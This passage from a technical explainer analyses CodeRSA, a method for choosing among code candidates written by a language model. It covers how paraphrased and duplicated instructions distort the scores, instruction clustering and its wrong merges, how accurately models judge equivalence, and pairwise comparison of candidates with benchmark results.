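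Any prior preference for one of the programs then decides the matter. The earlier example of "return the distinct elements" shows this well. With "in sorted order" as the only rival, the pragmatic listener chose the order-keeping program even when sorting had a prior of 0.6. Adding copies of the plain wording lowers that program's probability:

| Copies of the plain wording | Order-keeping program, equal priors | Order-keeping program, sorting has a prior of 0.6 |
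|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

With four copies, the listener switches to the sorting program, although neither the user's words nor the programs have changed. With enough copies, the last column falls to 0.4, the order-keeping program's prior.

CodeRSA treats all candidates as equally likely in advance, so no prior preference can determine its choice, and exact copies of i₀ alone could never change it. But the descriptions a model writes from code differ in wording, and a program's probability changes with the wording, which can put the wrong candidate first.

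### How the wrong program can win

Consider two candidate programs, A and B, and three instructions: the user's original, a paraphrase of it that the model wrote from A's code, and a rival instruction.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the rival | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Score if all three count separately | 0.30/0.95 = 0.32 | 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 |
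| Score if the paraphrase is merged with the original | 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 | 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 |

A is the better choice because it is more probable than B under the user's words and less probable under the rival instruction. B still wins when equivalent phrasings are not merged. The paraphrase follows the details of A's code more closely than the user's words do, so A is twice as probable under the paraphrase as under the user's words. The formula counts this against A, as if a user who wanted A would have asked for something else, even though the paraphrase makes the same request.

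In practice, the list would also include a description of B, which would probably fit B's code unusually well. The two penalties might roughly cancel out, but the size of each depends on how closely a description matches its own program, which has little to do with which program the user wants.

Repeated rivals cause trouble even when no paraphrase of the original is on the list. In this example, A and B suit the user's instruction equally well, and there are two rivals, q₁ and q₂:

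| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability under q₁ | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability under q₂ | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Score with one copy of q₁ | 0.30/0.42 = 0.71 | 0.30/0.46 = 0.65 |
| Score with three copies of q₁ | 0.30/0.62 = 0.48 | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 |

A wins when q₁ appears once, and B wins when it appears three times. The extra copies come from other candidates in the pool. If three of them follow the reading that q₁ describes, the model describes that reading three times. Another draw of ten programs might include only one such candidate, and then A would win. So the choice between A and B can depend on how many other candidates happen to follow that reading.

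The first version of CodeRSA scores candidates with logarithms, which changes the effect of equivalent phrasings but doesn't remove it. Scores nearer zero are better. In the example with rivals, A beats B when q₁ appears once (−0.162 against −0.170), but B beats A when it appears three times (−0.081 against −0.100). The example with the paraphrase is less sensitive. A still wins with one paraphrase on the list (−0.256 against −0.291), but adding a second paraphrase with the same probabilities puts B ahead (−0.226 against −0.231).

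### An argument for counting every wording

A reasonable argument against merging equivalent phrasings is that a user chooses a specific wording. If a program has ten natural descriptions, a user who wants it is less likely to type any one of them. On this view, paraphrase dilution is correct reasoning, because by Bayes' rule that lower probability should count against the program.

The answer depends on how people choose their words. Suppose a user first decides what to ask for and then how to phrase it. Writing M for the meaning of the original instruction,

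P(i₀ | c) = P(M | c) × P(i₀ | M)

The last factor is the probability of this phrasing among all the ways to make the same request. It is the same for every candidate c, so it doesn't affect their order. Ranking the candidates then requires only P(M | c), and each meaning needs to be listed only once.

This fails if the phrasing depends on the program. For instance, a user who is thinking of Python's `set` may be more likely to say "distinct" than "without repeats", and merging the two phrasings would throw away that small clue. But an unmerged list wouldn't measure the clue properly either, because the number of copies on CodeRSA's list reflects how many candidates followed a reading, not how many ways people have of asking for it. Merging seems better as long as the phrasings are equivalent.

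### Red buses and blue buses

Economists met the same problem decades ago in models of how people choose among options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, describes a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option j has a value vⱼ, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total:

P(j) = vⱼ / Σₖ vₖ

The pragmatic speaker's formula applies Luce's choice rule to instructions. The value of each instruction is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the program given that instruction. Luce derived the rule from an axiom called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, this means that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the rule gives two similar options too high a combined probability.

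McFadden gives the example of a choice between a pony and a bicycle, where half of people choose each. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, people who prefer ponies have no reason to change their minds. The sensible shares are therefore 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle, but Luce's rule gives each option 1/3.

The best-known example of the problem involves buses. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, starts with commuters who are w times as likely to drive as to take a blue bus, so cars have a share of w/(w + 1). If a red bus is added that differs only in color, Luce's rule lowers the share of cars to w/(w + 2). When w is 1, as in Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, the share of cars falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

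Removing a duplicate causes the opposite error. If half of commuters drive, a quarter take the red buses, and a quarter take the blue buses, withdrawing the red buses should leave half driving and half on the blue buses. Luce's rule predicts that two thirds will drive, because it keeps the odds of driving versus taking a blue bus at two to one. This would require some red-bus passengers to switch to driving even though an identical bus is still running.

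Duplicates do more harm in reranking than in the bus problem. The axiom protects the odds between two instructions for the same program, but a reranker compares the original instruction's share across different programs. This is like asking which of two towns has the larger share of drivers. Suppose that the values of cars, buses and trains are 30, 10 and 2 in town A, and 30, 2 and 14 in town B. By Luce's rule, 71% of people in A drive and 65% in B. Painting the buses in three colours triples the number of bus options and changes these shares to 48% in A and 60% in B. The order of the towns reverses for the same reason as in the example with q₁ and q₂, which uses the same numbers.

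A better formula for valuing each option separately wouldn't solve this because, as McFadden argues, any such formula has no information about which options are similar. For the same reason, taking logarithms doesn't cure paraphrase dilution. One remedy Betancourt suggests is to leave out options that are too similar to the others, which is close to what CodeRSA does when it merges instructions.

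Betancourt adds that Luce's rule can predict correctly if the second bus changes something, such as the waiting time, because some drivers may then switch. The equivalent for code would be an instruction that looks like a paraphrase but adds a requirement. "Return the distinct elements in sorted order" shares most of its words with the plain wording, but removing it from the list as a paraphrase would remove the evidence against the sorting program.

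### Competition between wordings inside a language model

Language models have a related problem when answering questions. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" higher if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

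Choosing the most probable string therefore favors answers that have few paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" is improbable in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, possibly because many right answers there are stock phrases, which the correction penalizes.

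A more direct correction would add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition in this way. For each listed answer ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set containing ℓ and its synonyms. For a question x, the total is

Σ over ℓ of [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

The paper also gives a condition under which the competition can't change which answer wins. Suppose the top two listed answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and all unlisted strings together have 0.15. Even if all of that 0.15 belonged to synonyms of the second answer, its total would be only 0.25, so the first answer would still win. CodeRSA has no such simple condition for unmerged instructions, because each candidate's score has a different denominator.

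Semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about an answer, also groups strings by meaning. Four equally likely wordings of one answer have an entropy of 2 bits if each wording counts separately. If they count as one group, the entropy is 0, which better describes a model that gives only one answer.

In these cases, the wordings compete for probability because they are outputs of the model. The probabilities of all possible outputs after a prompt add up to one, so a higher probability for "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath". In CodeRSA, the instructions are prompts instead, and a program can be highly probable after several of them.

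Holtzman and colleagues demonstrate the difference with the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". After "the bar closed because", "it was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, though the two explanations are equally good. When the researchers instead used each explanation as the prompt, the continuation "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 in both cases.

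Paraphrase dilution in CodeRSA therefore comes from the way the speaker's formula adds up the model's probabilities, not from the probabilities themselves, so changing the list of instructions is enough to correct it. CoderReviewer is more like the multiple-choice test, because it measures how likely the model is to write the user's exact words after seeing the code, and every other good description takes some probability away from those words.

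### Merging instructions in CodeRSA

A later 2025 version of CodeRSA merges equivalent instructions before it compares them. It starts with ten candidates and eleven instructions, as the first version does, and then forms clusters in three steps.

1. For every pair of instructions, the same model judges whether the two are equivalent. Its prompt is "three-shot", meaning that it includes three worked examples of such judgements. Eleven instructions make 55 pairs.
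2. The software builds a graph with one node for each instruction. It draws an edge between two nodes if the model judged that pair equivalent.
3. Each connected component of the graph becomes an instruction cluster. A connected component is a set of nodes that one can travel between along edges, with no edge leading out of the set.

The value e(i, j) is 1 if the model judges instructions i and j equivalent, and 0 otherwise. Two instructions belong to the same cluster if a chain of instructions connects them, with e = 1 for each consecutive pair. For example, if the model links "remove repeats" to "drop duplicates", and "drop duplicates" to "return the distinct elements", all three belong to the same cluster even if the model misses the link between the first and the last. This makes up for missed judgements, but a single wrong link can also join two clusters that should be separate.

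The number of clusters doesn't have to be fixed in advance, which is useful because nobody knows how many readings the ten candidates will follow. The main cluster is the one that contains the original instruction.

Cao and colleagues publish the clusters for the earlier HumanEval task about how often a number appears in a list:

| Cluster | Candidates the instructions came from | What the instructions ask for |
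|---|---|---|
| Main | 1, 6, 8 | The largest number that appears at least as often as its value |
| 2 | 5, 10 | The most frequent number |
| 3 | 4, 7 | The smallest or largest number that appears more than once |
| 4 | 3 | The first missing positive integer |
| 5 | 2, 9 | The first number that appears at least as often as its value |

Counting the user's own instruction, four of the eleven instructions make the original request. Merging equivalent phrasings reduces the eleven instructions to five clusters, although cluster 3 is questionable because it groups requests for the smallest repeated number with requests for the largest.

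### From clusters to a chosen program

CodeRSA still uses the model's probability P(c | i) as the literal listener, but it now needs one value for each cluster instead of one for each instruction. For any cluster K other than the main cluster, it takes the mean:

L(c, K) = (1/|K|) × Σ P(c | i), summed over the instructions i in K

where |K| is the number of instructions in the cluster. A sum without the division would leave the bus problem unsolved, since a cluster with three copies of q₁ would still have three times the weight. The mean of three exact copies is the same as the value of one, so in the example with rivals A wins again, by 0.71 to 0.65.

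The main cluster M is an exception. CodeRSA takes the program's probability under the user's own words and ignores the paraphrases:

L(c, M) = P(c | i₀)

This rule matters when a paraphrase comes from one of the candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that candidate X has a probability of 0.10 under the user's instruction and 0.70 under a paraphrase written from X's own code, while Y has 0.30 and 0.10. Both have 0.10 under the only rival instruction. If the main cluster used a mean, X would have 0.40 and Y 0.20, and X would win with a score of 0.80 to Y's 0.67. With the user's words alone, Y wins with 0.75 to X's 0.50. The mean would reward X for fitting a paraphrase of its own code, whereas A was penalized in the unmerged example. Scoring the main cluster by the user's words alone prevents both errors.

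The pragmatic speaker then chooses among clusters. CodeRSA applies a temperature τ to each candidate c, written τ(c) because it can differ between candidates:

S(M | c) = L(c, M)^(1/τ(c)) / Σ L(c, K)^(1/τ(c)), summed over all clusters K, including M

CodeRSA applies a temperature, the same operation that makes sampling more or less random, to a program's values under different clusters instead of to token probabilities. A calibration parameter, α, adjusts how strongly CodeRSA applies it. The temperature reduces the enormous ratios between program probabilities, which the first version handled with logarithms. If a program has a log-probability of −29 under the original instruction and −61 under a single rival, its score without a temperature differs from 1 by about one part in 80 trillion. Most candidates that suit the original better than the rival would then be nearly tied. At a temperature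 of 50, the score is 0.65, so another candidate can score higher or lower.

Giving each candidate its own temperature can also keep length from affecting the choice, as the ratio of logarithms largely did in the first version. Suppose one program has log-probabilities of −20 and −30 under the original and rival instructions, and a program twice as long has −40 and −60. Per token, the two programs suit the instructions equally well. At a shared temperature of 20, however, the shorter one scores 0.62 and the longer one 0.73. With temperatures of 20 and 40, both score 0.62.

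The last step is the pragmatic listener, now applied to the main cluster:

L₁(c | i₀) ∝ S(M | c) × P(c)

Since the priors are still equal, the listener returns the candidate with the highest S(M | c).

On the HumanEval task, clustering selects the correct program, code_01, which scores 0.32. Code_09, a shorter program that leaves out two of the requirements, scores 0.25. A program that suited all five clusters equally well would score 0.20, so neither program identifies the main cluster very strongly. The scores are close because the temperature is high. The log-probabilities from the first version suggest a temperature of around 50 for both programs.

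Cao and colleagues explain code_09's lower score by its relatively high value for another cluster, which reduces its share for the main one. They call this other cluster Cluster_4. It is probably cluster 5 in the table, numbered from zero, because cluster 5 contains the description that the model wrote from code_09. That description asks for the first suitable number instead of the greatest, which is a difference in behaviour, so the penalty is justified. The three paraphrases in the main cluster no longer lower code_01's score. But the first version also chose code_01 without merging anything, so this task doesn't show that clustering can correct a wrong choice.

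Clustering adds 55 judgements for each task, but it also makes some probability calculations unnecessary. CodeRSA doesn't use a program's probability under the paraphrases in the main cluster, so it could skip 30 of the 110 calculations on this task. The method is still slow. Cao and colleagues report that 500 tasks take nearly six hours on one A100 processor, or about 40 seconds each.

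## What clustering gained in tests, and where it merges wrongly

In 2025, before Cao and colleagues replaced clustering with comparisons between pairs of candidates, they tested the clustering method on HumanEval and 257 MBPP tasks. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each wrote ten candidates per task at a temperature of 1.0. CodeRSA with clustering was about two to three points more accurate than CoderReviewer and up to five points more accurate than Coder. Its best result on MBPP with the Llama model was 59.53%, or 153 of the 257 tasks.

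A lead of two to three points is only five to eight MBPP tasks, or three to five HumanEval tasks. Suppose CodeRSA and CoderReviewer differed on 30 of the MBPP tasks, and CodeRSA was right on 18 of them. It would lead by 2.3 points, but 30 coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The first version of CodeRSA, which did no merging, beat CoderReviewer by four points and Coder by seven on HumanEval. Comparing the two versions gives no sign that merging helps, but their experiments differ too much to show that it hurts.

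Better evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. In the 2025 version of the paper, accuracy dropped when Cao and colleagues removed the clustering step. That version shows the result as curves without a table, so the exact size of the drop is unclear. The drop is consistent with paraphrase dilution causing wrong choices, but it could also occur because clustering leaves fewer terms in the speaker's formula, whether or not the merged instructions mean the same thing. Merging instructions at random into clusters of the same sizes would help to tell these explanations apart.

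### Two wrong merges in one example

The published clusters for the HumanEval task about how often a number appears give a rare look at the model's judgements, and two of the five clusters are wrong. Besides cluster 3, which mixes the smallest repeated number with the largest, cluster 2 joins two requests for the most frequent number that have opposite rules for breaking ties. A single short list exposes both mistakes:

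| Cluster | Correct output for `[1, 1, 2, 2]` |
|---|---|
| Main | `2` |
| 2 | `1` under one tie-breaking rule, `2` under the other |
| 3 | `1` for the smallest, `2` for the largest |
| 4 | `3` |
| 5 | `1` |

Clusters 2 and 3 contain only two instructions each, so the model must have accepted each of these pairs directly. If the other clusters are right, 48 of the 55 pairs on this task have different meanings, and the model wrongly accepted two of them, or about 4%. But the five clusters came from six to nine accepted pairs, so between 22% and 33% of the accepted pairs were wrong. Most pairs in a list like this are not equivalent, so even a low error rate on them can make a large share of the merges wrong.

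The mistakes probably did no harm here. Coder ranks the incomplete program, code_09, first, while clustering selects the correct one, code_01, by 0.32 to 0.25. Splitting the two bad clusters would give seven clusters instead of five. If the two extra clusters had about as much weight as the existing rivals, the scores would fall to roughly 0.24 and 0.18, and code_01 would still be selected.

### Merging too much and merging too little

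When CodeRSA wrongly merges two rival instructions, it replaces a program's probabilities under them with their mean. If a program has a probability of 0.40 under "largest repeated number" and 0.02 under "smallest repeated number", the two instructions should add 0.42 to its denominator. After the merge they add only 0.21, so the evidence against the program is half as strong.

A wrong merge with the main cluster is worse. CodeRSA scores that cluster by the user's own words alone, so a rival that ends up there no longer counts at all. The earlier example of "return the distinct elements" shows the difference. The only rival is "return the distinct elements in sorted order", and the sorting program has a prior of 0.6:

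| Clustering | Probability of the order-keeping program |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 |
| One paraphrase left unmerged | 0.55 |
| Three paraphrases left unmerged | 0.49 |
| The rival merged into the main cluster | 0.40 |

One wrong merge does more damage than three missed ones, because it removes the only evidence against sorting. If the list had several rival instructions, losing one would matter less. If the model accepts so many pairs as equivalent that every instruction ends up in the main cluster, every candidate scores 1 and CodeRSA has no basis for choosing.

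CodeRSA's use of connected components makes wrong merges more likely. If the model matches instruction A to B and B to C, all three join one cluster, even if the model correctly judges that A and C differ. For example:

- A: "Return the largest number that appears at least as often as its value."
- B: "Return a number that appears at least as often as its value."
- C: "Return the first number that appears at least as often as its value."

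B doesn't specify which number to return, so a lenient judge might match it to both A and C. But for `[1, 1, 2, 2]`, A requires 2 and C requires 1.

The user's own instruction could easily be B. "Return the distinct elements" doesn't specify the order, so a lenient judge might match it both to a description that keeps the original order and to one that sorts. All three would then be in the main cluster, and CodeRSA could no longer use the contrast between the two readings. Clustering may therefore fail most often on ambiguous instructions, where pragmatic reasoning could help most. HumanEval would rarely expose this weakness, since most of its descriptions are clear.

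Some simple arithmetic shows how lopsided the risk is. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 5% of the pairs that differ, and its errors are independent. If four instructions belong in the main cluster and seven don't, there are 28 pairs with one instruction from each group. The chance that at least one rival gets into the main cluster is 76%. Even with an error rate of 1%, it is 25%. Missed matches do much less damage. Four equivalent instructions will stay in one cluster 97% of the time even if the model misses a fifth of the matches between them. (Real errors are not independent, since similar instructions are easier to confuse.)

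A stricter rule, requiring every pair in a cluster to match, would prevent chains, but the same four instructions would stay together only 26% of the time. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use a compromise to group programs. The first program in each cluster is its representative. Each later program joins a cluster if the judge matches it to that cluster's representative, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. The results changed little when they shuffled the programs.

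CodeRSA could do the same with instructions, using the user's instruction as the first representative. A description could then join the main cluster only by matching the user's words directly, and the software would usually need far fewer than 55 comparisons. A vague instruction would still be a problem, because descriptions of two different readings could both match it.

### How well models judge equivalence

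The closest measurements of this kind of judgement are for pairs of programs, not pairs of instructions. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models whether two programs always produce the same result. Half of the 2,400 pairs were equivalent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0%. Of the two models used in the CodeRSA experiments, one, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 60.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a successor to the other, scored 55.3%.

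CodeRSA's prompt includes three worked examples of equivalence judgements, but such examples may not help much. When Li and colleagues added four to their own prompt, none of the four models they tested improved by more than two points.

An overall score near 50% can come from guessing or from giving the same answer nearly every time. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, separated the two kinds of error. They took solutions to programming contest problems and treated two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the tests, and as different if only one did. These are some of their results for pairs of Python programs:

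| Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Different pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66% | 54% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to almost everything. A judge that did the same with instructions would put all eleven in one cluster. CodeLlama-13B had the opposite bias and would leave most paraphrases unmerged. The effect of clustering could therefore depend heavily on which model is the judge, even among models of similar size.

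The prompt may matter too. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same 400 pairs from a part of EquiBench that uses renamed variables. It scored 75.5% in Li and colleagues' test and 54% in Sun and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt and a slightly different version of the model.

The strongest model in Sun and colleagues' main test, o4-mini, also made more errors on harder problems. The share of non-equivalent program pairs it wrongly accepted as equivalent rose from 5.5% at the easiest level to 33.3% at the hardest, while the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%. Structural similarity between two programs also made it more likely to accept a non-equivalent pair. It gave inconsistent answers on 18% of the 900 comparisons that Sun and colleagues ran three times each.

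They then studied 81 pairs on which o4-mini had disagreed with the benchmark's label in at least two of the three runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, both gave the same answer as o4-mini on 24 of these. In 17 of the 81, o4-mini's answer was correct or at least defensible, and the label was at fault.

Judging whether two instructions are equivalent should be easier than judging whether two programs are. The difference between two instructions is often visible in a single word, such as "smallest" or "largest", while the difference between two programs may appear only after many steps of a loop. The published CodeRSA clusters are consistent with this, since the model kept most of the different requests apart. But a one-word difference is also easy to miss when everything else matches, and the same problem occurs with programs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, o3-mini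 correctly judged two graphics-processor programs equivalent. It gave the same answer after the researchers introduced a bug by deleting a command that makes parts of the program wait for one another.

A stronger judge of equivalence can do much better. Bouchard and colleagues grouped sampled programs to predict whether a model's answer was correct, on the theory that a confident model writes equivalent programs each time. They first tried a language-inference model, a small model trained to recognise when one text implies or contradicts another. It put nearly all the programs in one cluster, and predictions based on its clusters were close to chance in most settings.

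They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether two programs were equivalent. When they checked its clusters by running the code, purity was above 93%, so the clusters contained few programs that didn't belong. Missed merges were more common, with between 10.3% and 17.9% of the Python programs left outside a cluster they belonged in. For CodeRSA, this balance would be better than the reverse, because missed merges usually do less harm than wrong ones. CodeRSA uses the same small model to write code, describe it and judge the descriptions. The method doesn't require this, and a larger model could make the 55 short comparisons.

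### Checking a merge by running code

Another way to catch wrong merges is to look for an input on which two programs give different outputs. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, do this with a system called ProbeGen. A language model reads the code of both programs and writes inputs that might reveal a difference. ProbeGen runs the programs on these inputs, and the model uses the outputs to write better ones. One real difference proves that the programs aren't equivalent, but they may still differ even if ProbeGen finds none. The unit tests caught some wrong programs that it had missed.

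Many of the differences ProbeGen finds are irrelevant. For example, two programs that take a number of students may handle −5 differently, but no user would ask about −5 students. ProbeGen therefore has a second step, which uses a model to judge from the task, the input and the two outputs whether the difference matters.

Allamanis and Yin ran ProbeGen on about 10,000 model-written programs for LBPP, a fairly new set of Python problems. They had told the models to write as, for instance, a "careless" or "tired" programmer to get a wide range of mistakes. ProbeGen found that 24.3% of the programs that passed all of LBPP's unit tests differed from the reference solution in a way that mattered. Two researchers checked a sample of these cases and agreed with 77.1% of them, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%.

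The researchers sometimes disagreed about which differences matter. In one task, the program counts how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. Two programs gave different counts only because they converted the Greek letters "ΣΣ" to lower case differently. This difference hardly matters in a student exercise, but it could in software for Greek users.

ProbeGen can also group candidates. It starts with all of them in one cluster, picks two from the largest cluster, and searches for an input that separates them. It then runs every candidate on that input and splits the clusters according to the outputs. After ten rounds of this, Allamanis and Yin measured how often the programs in the largest cluster were correct:

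| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No selection | 40.6% |
| Largest cluster, random inputs | 40.6% |
| Largest cluster, ProbeGen without its filter | 40.6% |
| Largest cluster, ProbeGen | 44.6% |

Without the filter, the gain disappears, probably because irrelevant differences split correct programs into separate clusters. Missed merges can also undo the benefit of grouping in CodeRSA.

But the filter also makes ProbeGen less useful for ambiguous instructions. It discards differences that the task description leaves open, such as the order of a list. If one program for "remove duplicates from a list" returns `[3, 1, 2]` and another returns `[1, 2, 3]`, the filter may treat them as the same. That is sensible unless the user cares about order, in which case the filter has merged two different readings of the instruction.

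The same idea could help check CodeRSA's instruction clusters, because each induced instruction describes a candidate program that can be run. In the example above, the descriptions in cluster 3 came from candidates 4 and 7. If those descriptions are accurate, running both programs on `[1, 1, 2, 2]` would return different results, 1 and 2, and the software could reject the merge. However, CodeRSA would lose a practical advantage, since it currently never has to run unchecked code. The check could also separate two good paraphrases if one of the programs had a bug that its description didn't mention.

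The main cluster is harder to check because the user's instruction has no program of its own. If two descriptions match the instruction but their programs behave differently, one program may have a bug, or the instruction may have two readings. Running the code would show the disagreement but not which explanation is right.

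## Comparing candidates in pairs instead of merging instructions

Merging instructions works only if the model can identify equivalent ones, and a single wrong merge can remove the most important evidence. In May 2026, Cao and colleagues published a version of CodeRSA that avoids these judgements by not clustering instructions. The model still writes ten candidate programs and describes each one, but the software then compares the candidates two at a time, using only the user's instruction and the descriptions of those two programs.

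### Two objections to comparing everything at once

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for comparing candidates in pairs. One is that it avoids paraphrase dilution, in which every extra wording of a request adds to the sum in the speaker's formula. Comparing two candidates involves only two induced instructions, so extra paraphrases can't enlarge the sum.

The other reason is that the model wrote all the candidates in response to i₀, so nearly all of them are fairly probable under i₀. Cao and colleagues write a candidate's log-probability under i₀ as B + εᵢ, where B is a high baseline that all the candidates share and εᵢ is that candidate's difference from it. Because B is high, every candidate seems to suit the user's words, and the scores bunch together. Suppose two programs both have a probability of 0.02 under the user's instruction, and probabilities of 0.01 and 0.002 under the only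 rival instruction. The speaker's formula gives them scores of 0.67 and 0.91. If both were 20 times as probable under the user's instruction, their scores would be 0.98 and 0.995.

This second problem seems less serious than the first, because multiplying every candidate's probability under i₀ by the same number brings the scores closer together without changing their order. Like exact copies of the user's request, a shared baseline is harmless unless the score includes something else, such as a prior preference for one program.

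### A match between two programs

Let L(i, c) be the literal listener's score for program c under instruction i, on a logarithmic scale, and let dⱼ be the induced instruction that the model wrote from candidate cⱼ. For a match between cᵢ and cⱼ, CodeRSA first computes

U(i, j) = L(i₀, cᵢ) − L(dⱼ, cᵢ)

which is how much better cᵢ fits the user's words than it fits the description of its opponent. It does the same for cⱼ and subtracts:

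Δ(i, j) = U(i, j) − U(j, i)

If this margin is positive, cᵢ wins. Here is a match for "return the distinct elements", with invented log-probabilities:

| | Order-keeping program | Sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Under the user's instruction | −20 | −18 |
| Under the opponent's description | −32 | −24 |
| U | 12 | 6 |

The order-keeping program wins by 6. Coder would instead return the sorting program, which is more probable under the user's instruction. The shared baseline does not affect the margin. Adding 5 to both numbers in the first row changes the values of U to 17 and 11, but the difference is still 6.

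Each of the ten candidates plays the other nine. Its win rate is

pair(cᵢ) = (wins + ½ × draws) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidates. CodeRSA also computes avg(cᵢ), the candidate's average support, which is the mean of its scores under the induced instructions. This takes the place of a prior. The final score is

score(cᵢ) = z(pair(cᵢ)) + z(avg(cᵢ))

where z converts each value into the number of standard deviations above or below the pool's average, so that the two terms are on the same scale. Cao and colleagues also tried giving the terms unequal weights in four settings, which never gained more than 0.3 points.

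All of this relies on accurate, specific descriptions. The model is prompted to describe what the code does without guessing what its author intended, and to mention details such as ordering and the removal of duplicates. Cao and colleagues read 400 of the descriptions and judged 70% correct, 24% partly correct and 6% wrong. About 85% were specific enough to distinguish the program from similar ones. The most common fault was a missing detail, which weakens the contrast between two programs if that detail is what distinguishes them.

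### Nine wins out of nine

MBPP+ task 784 asks for "the product of first even and odd number of a given list". For `[3, 8, 5, 6]`, the answer is 8 × 3 = 24. Llama-3-8B wrote ten programs for this task. Coder and CoderReviewer both chose one that takes two numbers, `even` and `odd`, and multiplies them. CodeRSA chose one that finds the two numbers in the list.

| | Chosen by Coder and CoderReviewer | Chosen by CodeRSA |
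|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | No | Yes |
| Coder's score | −23.06 | −36.67 |
| CoderReviewer's score | −69.93 | −72.85 |
| Matches won | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| What its description asks for | The product of two numbers, one even and one odd | The product of the first even and first odd numbers in a list |

The wrong program is about 800,000 times as probable as the right one under the user's instruction, mainly because it is short and simple. Subtracting Coder's score from CoderReviewer's leaves the Reviewer term, which is −46.87 for the wrong program and −36.18 for the right one. The Reviewer term therefore favors the right program by a factor of about 44,000, which is too small to offset the factor of 800,000 in Coder's score.

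In pairwise matches, the wrong program's simplicity counts against it. Cao and colleagues explain that this program, a generic multiplication function, fits many of its opponents' descriptions reasonably well, so the user's instruction doesn't single it out. The right program, however, fits the user's instruction much better than it fits a request to multiply any two numbers.

Like the HumanEval task in the first version of the paper, this example involves a program that drops stated requirements. The instruction isn't seriously ambiguous. Running the wrong program on any list would have exposed the error immediately, because the program expects two inputs and would receive one.

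### Results in twelve settings

Cao and colleagues tested four open-weight models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, which makes 12 settings. In each setting they generated ten candidates per task and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Every method chose from the same candidates. The table shows average selection accuracy, and its last column shows how much of the gap between random choice (0%) and perfect selection (100%) CodeRSA closed.

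| Benchmark | Model | Random choice | CoderReviewer | Consensus-WUCS | CodeRSA | Headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 47.8 | 41% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 32% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 71.2 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 31% |
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-70B | 47.4 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 39% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 40.5 | 41.2 | 44.6 | 27% |
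| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 37% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 74.3 | 69.6 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 44% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-70B | 61.1 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 33% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-8B | 15.1 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 17% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 10% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 41.8 | 44.9 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 40% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-70B | 36.9 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 39.5 | 30% |

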